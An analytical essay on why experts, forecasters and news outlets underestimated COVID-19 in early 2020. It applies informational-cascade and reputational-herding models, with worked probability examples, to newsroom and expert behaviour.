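The same experts were much better at judging the epidemic's eventual scale than at predicting the next Sunday's case count. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel gave a 66 per cent chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46 per cent chance of more than 250,000. The reported toll was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March had predicted 81,000.

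Whether the experts were overconfident depends on which ranges one checks. McAndrew and Reich report that the panel's 90 per cent intervals contained the weekly count all 13 times. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) examines the narrower 80 per cent intervals from the survey of 16 and 17 March. The panel's interval for 22 March ran from 7,061 to 24,180 cases, but the count was 33,404. Its interval for 29 March ended at 81,500, but the count was 139,061.

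Recchia and his colleagues also ran their own survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. The experts' forecasts were more accurate, but both groups generally underestimated the size of the epidemic. The survey took place in April, after Britain had locked down, so it doesn't show what experts believed earlier, when they were telling people to worry about flu.

The wording of earlier forecasting questions gives some indication of what their writers expected. The first survey in McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*, on 17 February, asked whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases by 1 April. On 21 February Good Judgment Open (2020) asked how many people would have died worldwide by 1 June, and the highest answer available was "More than 5,500". WHO's count passed that figure by 15 March, eleven weeks before the June date. Question writers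 normally try to cover the outcomes they think plausible, and these writers had not covered what happened.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus came closer on some questions. For Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020), the median forecast for 2 March was 7,850, and the count was 9,170. For the European count in Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of novel coronavirus will be reported* (2020), the median forecast for 27 March was 302,000, and the result was 287,000. Users could revise their forecasts until the day before the count on the first question and until the deadline on the second, so late revisions may explain much of this accuracy. Two questions are also too few to rank Metaculus against the experts.

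Investors were no quicker to react, even though they had money at stake. Slate Star Codex notes that the American stock market reached a record high on 12 February, nearly three weeks after the Chinese government closed off Wuhan. It dates the market's plunge to mid-March, which seems late, because Cass Sunstein was already discussing "plummeting stock prices" in Bloomberg Opinion on 28 February. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they are only an indirect guide to how many deaths investors expected. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters put the chance of an American recession at 18 per cent in January and only 36 per cent in March.

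### Whether the statements matched the forecasts

The reassuring doctors were not outliers compared with the superforecasters. Someone who put the chance of 200,000 cases at 3 per cent on 20 February could honestly have said that the risk was low. Alexander concludes that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict in mid-February. He suspects that the people who prepared early gave disaster the same probability as the experts did but reacted to it differently.

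He compares this with a survey he once ran on cryonics, the freezing of brains in the hope that someone will revive them later. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for the procedure, gave it a 12 per cent chance of working. A control group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15 per cent, took that to mean it probably wouldn't work, and didn't consider it further.

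Using the 3 per cent forecast to defend the experts has two problems. First, it concerned one case count on one date, and someone could have accepted it while expecting a catastrophe by summer. McAndrew and Reich did not ask their panel about deaths by the end of the year until 16 March, so we don't know what the experts would have said in February. Second, even a 3 per cent chance matters when the stakes are high enough. A 3 per cent chance of the 1.4 million deaths in the earlier illustration is an expected 42,000 deaths, which is between the tolls of the two previous flu seasons.

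Offit's statement is harder to reconcile with the forecasts. A tenth of the toll of even a bad flu season, with 61,000 deaths, is about 6,000. Two weeks after he spoke, that figure was the bottom of the expert panel's 90 per cent interval. Offit was not on the panel, and a lot had happened in those two weeks, so the comparison doesn't show that he privately expected something worse. He seems to have believed what he said. He later joked to KFF Health News that if you are going to be wrong, you should "be wrong in front of millions of people".

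There is some testimony that officials' private views differed from their public ones. In late February, Peter Sandman, the risk-communication expert whom Kelsey Piper had quoted, was answering reporters' questions with his colleague Jody Lanard. In *Four COVID-19 Emails to Four Journalists* (Sandman 2020), they wrote that many officials considered containment a long shot but had given the public the impression that it would work. As a result, they wrote, people would be shocked when the government stopped quarantining travellers and began cancelling weddings. Sandman and Lanard had decades of contact with health officials, but they named no one who had said one thing and believed another.

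A person can also hold two views at once without deceiving anyone. Aaronson accepted by mid-to-late February that millions might die, but took several more weeks to feel that he should do something about it. One reader commented on his post that on 9 March he had calculated that if everyone in the country caught the virus and 1 per cent died, there would be about three million deaths. He thought this sounded crazy, so he divided it by 100 and told his friends to expect 30,000.

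### SARS, silent spread and masks

Experts expected the virus to fade mainly because of their experience with earlier outbreaks. In the KFF Health News investigation, Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security listed SARS, MERS, the 2009 swine flu, Ebola, Zika and two strains of bird flu. None had done as much damage in the United States as people had feared, and he thought this run of luck had given the country a "false sense of security". Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist at Georgetown University who admits he underestimated the virus at first, spoke of "a lot of fire alarms with no fire". According to Slate Star Codex, the CDC warned during the 2014 Ebola epidemic that there could be a million cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000.

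That is a real base rate, but it comes from a handful of viruses that spread in different ways. People in other countries also drew the opposite lesson from some of the same outbreaks. Adalja said Taiwan and South Korea had learned to test widely, trace contacts and isolate infected people quickly, while Americans had, in the reporter's words, "learned all the wrong lessons".

Some experts assumed that the new virus resembled SARS before they had much evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *The pandemic and the information network* (2020) describes an early New York Times report in which a Hong Kong professor who had helped identify the SARS virus said it was safe to assume that the new virus did not spread very easily. The virologist Vincent Racaniello read the remark aloud on his podcast on 12 January and said, "I don't know why you should assume that yet."

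The comparison with SARS soon became much weaker. In late January Good Judgment Open asked when deaths from the new virus would pass the SARS total of 774, and the latest answer it offered was "Not before 16 May 2020". Deaths passed that total on 9 February.

Doubt about symptomless spread had the same origin. People with SARS or MERS had not passed on those viruses before falling ill, so many scientists were sceptical of the first reports that people with the new virus did. The epidemiologist Mark Wilson defended this caution to KFF Health News, saying that jumping on an uncorroborated finding "can be just as bad as missing a new finding". That is a good rule for writing textbooks but less suitable for planning, because preparing for symptomless spread that never came would have done far less harm than being unprepared when it did.

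If the virus spread only from people with symptoms, healthy people had little reason to wear masks. The US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans not to buy masks, which hospitals badly needed, and the CDC did not recommend them for the general public until April. Because the early advice helped protect hospital supplies, many people, including Aaronson, later concluded that officials had lied.

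Alexander suspected the same thing but changed his mind after finding that the CDC had been giving this advice for about ten years, including during earlier outbreaks when masks were not in short supply. He attributes the advice to medical authorities' habit of treating a measure as ineffective until randomised trials prove otherwise. A well-known joke paper in the British Medical Journal illustrates the problem with this standard by pointing out that nobody had ever tested parachutes in such a trial. Alexander thought the evidence justified perhaps an 80 per cent chance that masks worked, which was more than enough to recommend something so cheap. If his explanation is right, the officials believed their advice, and their mistake was to demand proof before recommending a precaution.

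### The fear of panic

Officials and experts also worried about how the public would react to bad news. On 27 January, KFF Health News' *U.S. Coronavirus Count Has Ticked Up To 5* (2020) had a headline relaying experts' advice that "You Really Shouldn't Be Panicking". Sandman asked reporters who mentioned panic to name someone they had seen panic. He used the word only for dangerous or self-defeating acts by people too upset to think straight, so he did not count queuing for masks or running uphill after a tsunami warning. He thought people almost never go straight from apathy about a risk to panic because of what an official says, and that false reassurance is hardest on those who are already frightened.

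Withholding a warning for fear of panic can kill people. Sandman wrote that some officials and experts who knew a tsunami might be heading for the coasts of Southeast Asia in 2004 kept quiet because they thought a warning would cause panic. His emails draw on professional experience and give no figures for how often crowds panic, but sociologists who study disasters generally agree with him that mass panic is rare. They find that people in fires and floods usually stay with those they know and often help strangers.

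Sunstein's column in Bloomberg Opinion argued that fear distorts people's sense of probability. He described an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and only $10 when it was 99 per cent. When the threat was losing $20, the same change in probability raised the median from $1 to $18. Sunstein concluded that a frightening new disease would make people ignore how unlikely they were to catch it. He wrote that most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much, even if they were travelling to Italy.

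The experiment doesn't support that conclusion by itself. People who barely distinguish 1 per cent from 99 per cent may be too frightened of an unlikely event, but they may also be too calm about a likely one. Sunstein opened by saying that nobody could yet specify the magnitude of the threat. A writer at UnHerd asked at the time how he could then tell that people were exaggerating their own risk.

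The theory also came from work on a different kind of risk, terrorism. Sunstein (2002) developed it in *Probability Neglect* after the attacks of 11 September, when many Americans stopped flying. COVID-19 is contagious, unlike a hijacking, so each case could lead to several more. Sunstein was right that a resident of a city with three cases was in little danger that day, but precautions at that stage mattered mainly because they affected the number of cases a month later. A New York Times article that February also treated the fear as a bias. It cited research on how fear had raised people's estimates of the chance of a terrorist attack, and noted that the United States had only 12 confirmed cases.

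Sandman and Lanard took the opposite view in the same week as Sunstein's column. They wrote that "no self-respecting infectious disease expert" should use the flu death toll as a reason for calm, because people were worried about what the virus was about to do. They thought the media had over-reassured people more than they had sensationalized the threat. They praised Messonnier's warning of 25 February but wished she had described cancelled weddings and shortages more vividly. After Trump's news conference the next day, they complained that he had broken the first rule in their training manual, "Don't over-reassure", more often than any leader they had seen.

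People could follow their advice without predicting a pandemic. Sandman told his clients to describe the most likely outcome and the worst outcome that was not vanishingly unlikely, with about equal attention to each. He also told them to say repeatedly that they might be wrong and to mention how the threat might fizzle out. Under these rules, Schaffner could have said on 24 January that the virus would probably not become a serious problem in the United States, as long as he then explained what would happen if it did.

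### Fauci's defence and the experts who warned

Anthony Fauci, then the leading US infectious-disease official, defended his colleagues in a KFF Health News interview at the end of 2020. He said nobody could have predicted in January how dangerous the virus would become, and that expecting it to resemble SARS or MERS was "a reasonable assumption". He thought health authorities would lose credibility if they treated every new germ as a national disaster. He asked what people would have done if officials had told them to close the country "because of three or four cases".

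Fauci's argument is a good defence of some of the statements. On 24 January there were about 800 known cases, scientists did not know how easily the virus spread, and health authorities had stopped SARS, so it was reasonable for an expert to think containment likely. But the argument is about January. It doesn't cover the JAMA podcast, when deaths had already passed the SARS total, or Offit's interview, when the virus was spreading in Italy, South Korea and Iran. It is also a weak defence of the word "trivial", since someone who can't know how dangerous a virus will become has no basis for calling the risk trivial.

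His question about closing the country also leaves out the measures between doing nothing and closing it. Officials could have bought protective equipment, expanded testing, and told people that their advice might change quickly. Scientists at Fauci's own institute met on 10 January and began work on a vaccine five days later, although they knew the outbreak might end before anyone needed one. "We have no idea what is going to happen," he remembered them saying, "so why don't we just go ahead". He told them not to worry about the money.

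Some specialists were alarmed from the start. Adalja began writing about the virus on 20 January and considered it impossible to contain. He had grounds for his warning. In 2018 he had led a project and published a list of the features that allow a virus to cause a pandemic, including efficient spread between people, respiratory transmission, an appreciable death rate, a population without immunity and the lack of a vaccine or treatment. By the end of January, other experts could have checked most of the list against public reports, though they could not yet be sure how well the virus spread outside China.

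Daniel Lucey, an infectious-disease specialist at Georgetown, wrote about the outbreak on 7 January for a website of the Infectious Diseases Society of America. He called it "Disease X", WHO's term for an unknown pathogen that could cause a devastating epidemic. He might easily have been wrong at that stage, but his case became much stronger on 20 January, when the Chinese authorities revealed that 14 health workers had caught the virus. By 14 February the number had risen to 1,716.

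KFF Health News chose Adalja and Lucey in hindsight because they had been right, and it did not count how often specialists had raised similar alarms about viruses that faded. Their warnings therefore can't show that the public should have believed them over Schaffner in January, but they do show that qualified people disagreed in public. Lucey emailed a warning to journalists and about a dozen doctors and public health officials, and by his account he "just got silence".

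## How news outlets came to agree

In late January 2020, a reader who saw the flu comparison in one news outlet and checked another would often have found it there too. The strength of such agreement as evidence depends on how the outlets reached it. Eleven newsrooms that have each investigated a question provide far more evidence than eleven that have called the same professor. In 1992, economists published two versions of a model that quantifies this difference.

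### The informational cascade model

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives exact figures for the restaurant illustration that Schwarcz borrowed. A hundred diners choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone knows that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the diner whose hint favours A happens to choose first.

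The first diner goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a hint favouring A, which cancels out her own hint for B. That leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so she goes to A too. She would have done so whatever her own hint was, so her choice gives the third diner no new information. The third diner is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after that. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

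The people behind the second diner never learn her hint. If she had followed it, the third diner would have seen one choice for each restaurant, added her own hint for B, and gone to B. Banerjee calls this loss to everyone else the "herd externality". He shows that the group may do better if the first few people are kept from seeing each other's choices.

The other version comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In their model, an informational cascade begins when a person's choice no longer depends on her own private evidence. To apply this to newsrooms, suppose eleven outlets decide one after another whether a new virus is a serious threat, and each outlet's own reporting points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

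The first outlet publishes the conclusion its reporting supports, so the second can infer what the first found. If the second outlet's own reporting supports the opposite conclusion, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume, as Banerjee does, that it trusts its own reporting. If the first two outlets disagree, their reports cancel out, and the third is in the same position as the first. But if they agree, their combined evidence outweighs anything the third has found, so it follows them, and so does every outlet after it.

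The first two outlets are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. The chance that a cascade is wrong is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16

The table compares this result with other ways in which the eleven outlets might reach a verdict.

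| How the outlets decide | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all eleven agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each relies on its own reporting | 8% | 2% |
| Each sees the earlier verdicts and imitates when that is rational | 16% | 58% |
| All quote the same expert, who is right 70% of the time | 30% | 100% |

Imitation doubles the group's error rate compared with independent reporting, but it still makes sense for the individual outlet, which would be wrong 30 per cent of the time if it relied only on its own reporting. A later review, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues' *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024), likewise notes that watching others can pool information efficiently but can also lead to inaccurate decisions.

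The chance of a wrong cascade among imitators depends on what an undecided outlet does. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and his colleagues, undecided people toss a coin. Two matching choices may then reflect one person's evidence and one coin toss, so the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25 per cent.

Small differences in expertise can make imitation worse. If the first outlet is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone knows this, the second outlet defers to it even when its own reporting contradicts it. All eleven outlets then repeat the first outlet's judgement, so all are wrong 29 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call whoever is copied in this way a "fashion leader". The later outlets would be better off if the leader were slightly less accurate than they are, because the second outlet would then use its own reporting.

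The 30 per cent chance of error from relying on a single expert applies equally to relying on a single piece of evidence. If eleven journalists honestly read the same misleading report, they will all be wrong. Adding outlets that rely on the same expert or report does not reduce the chance of error, but adding independent sources does. The majority view of three independent experts, each right 70 per cent of the time, is wrong about 22 per cent of the time.

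These figures depend on strong assumptions. All eleven outlets are equally accurate and know it, their errors are independent, and either answer is equally likely at the start. They publish in a fixed order, decide only once and want only to be right. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The 70 per cent is arbitrary, not an estimate of how accurate newsrooms were in 2020.

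### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested whether people behave this way. They chose one of two urns without telling the participants which. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from it, then publicly predicted which urn it was after hearing the earlier predictions, and earned money if they were right. If the first predictions matched, it was rational for later participants to repeat them, whatever ball they had seen. Anderson and Holt report that cascades formed in most of the rounds where participants had reason to follow the earlier predictions.

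The experiment shows that people can fall into cascades when the rules resemble the model. Cascades are harder to recognise outside the laboratory, because people who all act alike may not be in one. In a cascade, no private evidence that a person might receive would change her choice. People in an ordinary herd have also all made the same choice so far, but someone with strong enough contrary evidence would still break away. To tell the two apart, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to find out what participants believed as well as what they chose. Old headlines show only what news outlets chose to publish, so they can't by themselves distinguish a cascade from a herd.

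### Did outlets imitate each other?

If there was a cascade among news outlets in early 2020, some newsrooms must have had worrying evidence of their own and set it aside because other outlets were calm. Later articles should also have drawn on earlier ones, and dissent should have disappeared once the first few outlets agreed.

The Bulwark attributes at least part of the late-January wave of flu comparisons to the KFF Health News article in which William Schaffner called the virus "a blip on the horizon". Besides the reprint in USA Today and the item in Axios, it names The Hill and Business Insider among the outlets that cited the article. But outlets that cited the article for Schaffner's quotation may have been relying on him, as a professor, rather than on the judgement of KFF Health News.

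Some newsrooms had evidence of their own. According to CNN (2020), the Washington Post health reporter Lena Sun, a former Beijing bureau chief, co-wrote a story on the outbreak as early as 8 January with a correspondent in China. The Post later urged America in a headline to "get a grippe". This would be a good example of a cascade if an editor there had discounted the paper's own reporting because competitors were calm. Neither CNN nor The Bulwark documents such a decision, at the Post or anywhere else, so this kind of imitation remains conjecture.

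In the cascade model, nobody dissents once a cascade has begun, so the dissent that persisted is evidence against a strict cascade. On 22 January the Washington Post ran an article saying the country was already "past the 'if' question" and had to ask how bad the outbreak would be. The next day the New York Times published a warning by Saad Omer, the director of the Yale Institute for Global Health, that there was "no excuse for not getting ready for the worst". The Dispatch's *Did the Media 'Minimize the Risk' of Coronavirus Early On?* quotes both. Liberal Currents also says that at least a substantial minority of the coverage was right from the outset.

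Journalism also differs from the model because articles usually include some of the evidence behind their verdict. Bikhchandani and his colleagues point out that if people can see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence will change the group's behaviour. An Axios editor who read the whole KFF Health News article would have learned that each patient seemed to be infecting about two others, but someone who saw only the headline or a tweet would not. Cascades therefore seem more likely among people who skim headlines than among reporters who read each other's work closely.

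### Did outlets rely on the same experts?

Media journalist Peter Kafka offered a simpler explanation in an April 2020 article, "What went wrong with the media's coronavirus coverage?" It appeared on Recode, the technology site that had published the February article about nervous investors. In a passage that The Dispatch quotes, Kafka wrote that journalists facing an unfamiliar disease "most often turned to experts and institutions for information" and passed on what they heard. Newsrooms that did this could reach the same view without copying one another.

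If Kafka was right, the same names and phrases should recur across outlets, and coverage should change when official advice changes. The history of Schaffner's remark fits the first prediction, and the advice on masks partially tests the second. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Forbes ran an article in late February whose headline told readers they did "NOT" need face masks and that masks might increase their risk of infection. People viewed it more than 4.5 million times. American officials reversed their advice in early April, and Forbes changed the article and its headline to match. Evidence of symptomless spread had also grown in the meantime, and this could also have prompted the changes.

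The journalist Kelsey Piper had seen reasons to worry, and told Vox readers on 6 February that nobody should scold people for being worried. She later said that she had not pushed hard enough. "I didn't want to step out ahead of public health officials," she wrote, in a thread that The Bulwark quotes. Those officials were still describing the risk as low. Piper added that the scientists she was quoting "too were trying not to sound alarmist". If scientists soften their warnings and journalists soften them again, the public hears something milder than either group believes. Piper was deferring to officials, though, and did not say she was following other news outlets.

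The experts may not have been independent of each other either. The Bulwark summarises Zeynep Tufekci's view that many of them took false reassurance from a paper from China in the New England Journal of Medicine, which suggested that the virus spread and killed at fairly low rates. If so, one paper influenced several experts, and those experts influenced dozens of articles. A reader who counted the articles would have greatly overestimated how many separate judgements were behind them.

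Kafka's explanation is incomplete, because experts disagreed. Omer and Michael Osterholm were as much experts as Schaffner, and Osterholm's caution appeared in the same KFF Health News article as the "blip" remark. Journalists still had to decide whom to call and which quotation to put at the top, and the need to consult specialists doesn't explain why so many chose the reassuring ones. Some editors may have thought those experts represented the majority, and given what forecasters believed at the time, they may have been right about that.

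Kafka concluded that journalists should get better at "not just saying what we do know, but what we don't know". Scott Alexander mocked this advice at Slate Star Codex by asking whether the world had enough ink and paper. The host of Global Player's podcast episode *What should the media learn from coronavirus?* listed Kafka's article among the references and asked what journalists should do "when we simply can't know what's true". Alexander has a point, since a list of unknowns has no natural end, but a reporter could easily have told readers that five articles rested on one interview.

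### Or did everyone read thin evidence in the same way?

News outlets may also have agreed because their journalists honestly drew the same conclusion from the same inadequate facts. In late January, those facts included the small number of cases outside China and the containment of SARS. If so, people with no reason to imitate journalists should have reached a similar view, and opinion should have changed roughly in step with the evidence.

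The forecasts and the stock market support this to some extent. Forecasters and investors benefit from being right even when the press is wrong, and in mid-February both groups were still calm. But they also read newspapers and listen to public health officials, so their calm is not fully independent evidence.

Thin evidence is a better explanation for the belief that the epidemic would probably be contained than for the advice not to worry. Piper and Jeremy Konyndyk had access to much the same public facts as the writers who compared the virus to flu, but they gave readers very different advice.

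Of the three explanations, reliance on a limited group of experts has the best support, because the quotations and Piper's testimony are direct evidence for it. The thin evidence about the virus helps explain why many of those experts were calm. Outlets may also have amplified the message by copying each other, but the main evidence for this is the spread of one article.

### The reversal in late February and March

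Cascade theory predicts that a little new public evidence can end such a consensus, however many outlets have joined it. In the example with eleven outlets, suppose the first two wrongly conclude that the virus is a minor threat and the next five follow them. Then a public report appears that points to danger and is as reliable as one outlet's own reporting. If the eighth outlet's reporting also points to danger, it has two pieces of evidence on each side and will trust its own reporting. The number of imitators doesn't affect this calculation, because they added no evidence.

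For this reason Bikhchandani and his colleagues call the conformity in a cascade "brittle". They calculated how much occasional public reports would help 1,000 people who decide in sequence, each with private evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time. Without any reports, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one report over the whole sequence, and to 98 per cent with ten.

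They add that any further public information is welcome once a cascade has begun, but an unreliable statement before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because it influences the first person's choice, which then reveals less about her own evidence. WHO's tweet of 14 January about "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission could have had this effect, though we can't tell whether it did.

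A lot of public information appeared after 21 February, when Italian doctors identified the outbreak in Lombardy. According to The Bulwark, by the last week of February the New York Times was running front-page stories about outbreaks in Europe, South Korea and Iran and the growing fear of a pandemic. From about 23 February, major outlets also persistently criticised President Trump's response. Tufekci dated the end of the complacency to about early March, but these articles suggest that it ended at least a week earlier at the leading newspapers.

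Some doctors first played down the virus and later warned about it. The Dispatch examined a video that Trump showed at a White House briefing in April to argue that the media had minimised the risk. In one clip, from 8 February, David Agus, a professor of medicine, told CBS viewers that the virus would not cause "a major issue in the United States". By the end of the month he was advising people to plan as if a big storm were coming. ABC's medical correspondent, Jennifer Ashton, said on 25 January that the virus was not yet as great a threat to Americans as flu. On 5 February, more than two weeks before the outbreak in Lombardy came to light, she called it "a global health crisis" and said that nobody knew what it would bring.

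Even after the change, journalists did not always connect the virus to the other stories they covered. On Sunday 1 March, the virus and the presidential campaign dominated five American political talk shows. In *The Sunday shows fail to link the coronavirus and the campaign* (CJR, 2020), Jon Allsop counted 54 questions to Democratic candidates, 45 of which were about campaign dynamics, such as who should drop out. Only three of the hosts asked a candidate about the virus.

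### When France took notice

The most detailed timeline of the change comes from France. *Spread of awareness of COVID-19 between December 2019 and March 2020* (Blanc, Rothier Bautzer and colleagues, 2024) compared three news sources with the memories of 868 academic researchers. It found 820 articles on the virus in the newspaper Le Monde, of which two appeared in the first half of January and 67 on 16 March alone. From 22 February, almost every section of the newspaper carried articles related to the virus.

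The broadcasting figures come from random samples of 30 evening television bulletins on France 2 and 30 morning radio bulletins on France Inter. From mid-January to the end of February, the virus took up about a fifth of the topics and airtime. From 1 March it filled almost the whole television bulletin, and after 12 March it filled more than half of the radio bulletin.

The researchers in the survey took notice more slowly. A quarter said they had realised the virus would be an important event in their lives before 18 February, half before 10 March and three quarters before 16 March, when the government announced a lockdown. So a quarter of them realised this in the six days before the announcement, more than two weeks after coverage of the virus had spread to almost every section of Le Monde. Stover described a similar delay in the United States.

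Blanc and colleagues also asked what had changed people's minds. Government decisions were the most common answer, at 36 per cent, followed by traditional or social media at 25 per cent and conversations with friends or colleagues at 22 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent mentioned reading scientific reports, although all the participants were academics. Those who credited the media had taken notice about a month earlier, on average, than those who credited changes in their personal lives.

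These answers are limited evidence because people gave them in 2022, two years after the events, and the sample was not representative even of French academics. The media analysis measured only how much attention the virus received, so a bulletin full of experts urging calm would have counted the same as one full of warnings.

### A cascade or new facts?

The dates and the participants' own explanations suggest that new facts drove the French change more than the collapse of a cascade did, although its speed resembles one. Coverage spread through Le Monde as the Italian government sealed off towns, and the last surge of researchers changing their minds came as the French government banned large gatherings and prepared a lockdown. Conversations with friends may also have had some influence, but people who changed their minds because of the coming lockdown did not need to see others do so first.

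A quick reversal is good evidence of a cascade only if the news that caused it was minor. Some of the examples from Bikhchandani and his colleagues don't meet this condition. In one New Mexico village, the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent in 1949. They suggest that a mistaken cascade may have formed and then reversed. But the villagers had also found that the new corn tasted worse, which was reason enough to stop growing it. Likewise, an epidemic in a rich European country was enough to change the mind of a careful person who had not been copying other people's views.

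Smaller news earlier in the year is a better test. By the end of January, WHO had confirmed human-to-human transmission and declared an international emergency, and the Chinese government had closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Each of these events was probably at least as informative as one newsroom's own reporting, so any one of them should have broken a textbook cascade. Yet BuzzFeed and the Washington Post published their best-known flu comparisons after the closure of Wuhan, and the Post's appeared after WHO's declaration too.

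Someone who favours the cascade explanation could reply that when a cascade breaks, people go back to their own evidence, so coverage is mixed at first instead of immediately becoming a cascade of alarm. Coverage was mixed in early February, when Ashton changed her message and Vox contradicted its own tweet within three days. But it had been mixed in January too, which we would also expect if no cascade had ever formed.

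New facts don't explain everyone's behaviour in late February either. On 25 February, four days after the news from Lombardy, the radio host Rush Limbaugh complained that the media were hyping a pandemic to bring down President Trump. On 28 February Trump said the press was "in hysteria mode". Both men had access to the same reports from Italy as the newspapers they were attacking. A purely informational model assumes that everyone just wants to be right, so it leaves out political loyalty and the penalties people face for contradicting their own side.

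## Why warning early was costly to those who warned

Several people who could have raised the alarm in early 2020 later said that they or their colleagues had worried about how doing so would look. The infectious-disease specialist Céline Gounder told KFF Health News that experts had hesitated to call the outbreak the big pandemic they had long anticipated "for fear of seeming alarmist". Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, worried about the virus from the beginning and said so on Twitter, but she said that public health officials weigh such fears against the fact that most small outbreaks abroad never become global threats. Mark Wilson, who had defended scientists' caution about symptomless spread, said, "If you cry wolf too often, people will never pay attention." Lawrence Gostin described the same problem from the listener's side in his remark about fire alarms with no fire.

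A journalist at UnHerd admitted in April 2020 that people in government and the media have bosses to please and reputations to protect. If they keep talking about 10 per cent risks, he wrote, then nine times out of ten nothing happens and they look stupid, "so it's in our interests to stay quiet". His first article on the virus, in January, had the headline "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death". He still thought the headline was true, but only because it committed him to almost nothing.

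Some early warners were ridiculed, as in Recode's article about nervous investors. Others faced the more serious charge of racism. Scott Alexander at Slate Star Codex complained of constant attempts to blame "alarmism" on anti-Chinese racism. One of his examples is a February Washington Post article that urged readers to be wary of an aggressive government response because it might "scapegoat marginalized populations". Zeynep Tufekci, in the essay that Defense One reprinted, says that the New York Times article on travel to China called travel bans racist, especially since nobody had imposed them for flu.

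The worry about racism was reasonable, since people did harass Asians during the epidemic and governments have misused quarantines before. But people's motives for warning about a virus don't affect how fast it spreads, and a scientist who feared the virus now had to consider whether she would sound like a bigot.

Nobody knows how often fear for their reputation kept experts quiet, because the warnings they decided not to give can't be counted. The known penalties in the West were fairly mild. Daniel Lucey's warning got no response, and neither Alexander nor Tufekci names anyone who lost a job for speaking up. In Wuhan, by contrast, the police had reprimanded Li Wenliang. Experts also had other reasons for staying quiet. Nicole Lurie, a senior preparedness official under President Obama, blamed wishful thinking, and said that some specialists had focused so much on bioterrorism that they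 couldn't imagine a natural threat being as bad.

### Wrong in company and wrong alone

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes remarked that it is better for one's reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) develops a similar idea in a model where managers copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. This is bad for society but can be rational for a manager who cares about her standing in the job market. Economists call it reputational herding. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of lecture slides, works through a simple version of the model that is easy to adapt to commentators on an epidemic.

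Suppose Anna and then Ben tell the public whether they think a new virus will cause a disaster, when both outcomes seem equally likely. Each has an even chance of being a good judge or a poor one, and neither knows which. A good judge's private impression is right 80 per cent of the time, and a poor judge's 50 per cent. The crucial assumption is that two good judges always form the same impression, because they read the same evidence, which may mislead them both. Once the outcome is known, the public works out how likely each is to be a good judge.

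Anna says the virus will fade, but Ben privately thinks it will be a disaster. The table shows what the public will think of Ben if it assumes both statements are honest.

| What Ben says | Outcome | Chance that Ben is a good judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Anna | Both are right | 65% |
| Agrees with Anna | Both are wrong | 46% |
| Contradicts Anna | Ben is right | 53% |
| Contradicts Anna | Ben is wrong | 13% |

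Ben's impression and Anna's cancel out, so he considers both outcomes equally likely. His rating will average 33 per cent if he contradicts her and about 56 per cent if he agrees, so he agrees. Being wrong alone would badly damage his rating, and even being right alone would raise it less than being right with Anna, because their disagreement shows that at least one of them is a poor judge. If the public realises that he would have agreed whatever he thought, it learns nothing about him and his rating stays at 50 per cent, which is still better than 33. On these numbers Keynes's remark is slightly too strong, since Ben would rather be right alone than wrong with Anna.

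If good judges' errors were independent, Ben would be rated 62 per cent if right and 29 per cent if wrong, whatever Anna had said. With even odds, he would have no reason to copy her. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that this kind of herding required good judges to make some of the same mistakes. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this requirement holds only in special cases, such as this one with even odds.

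Suppose instead that everyone starts with a 60 per cent belief that the virus will fade, and that errors are independent. Ben's impression and Anna's still cancel out, which leaves him at 60 per cent. His expected rating is now 48 per cent if he agrees with her and 42 per cent if he doesn't. This is closer to the situation in January 2020, when most people expected the outbreak to fade. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that herding is certain to begin if enough people speak in turn, whatever the public believed at first.

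Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish informational cascades from reputational herding, in which people who care about their reputation may prefer to "hide in the herd", where nobody can evaluate them individually. Gounder's testimony fits reputational herding better, because the experts she describes were afraid of how a warning would sound.

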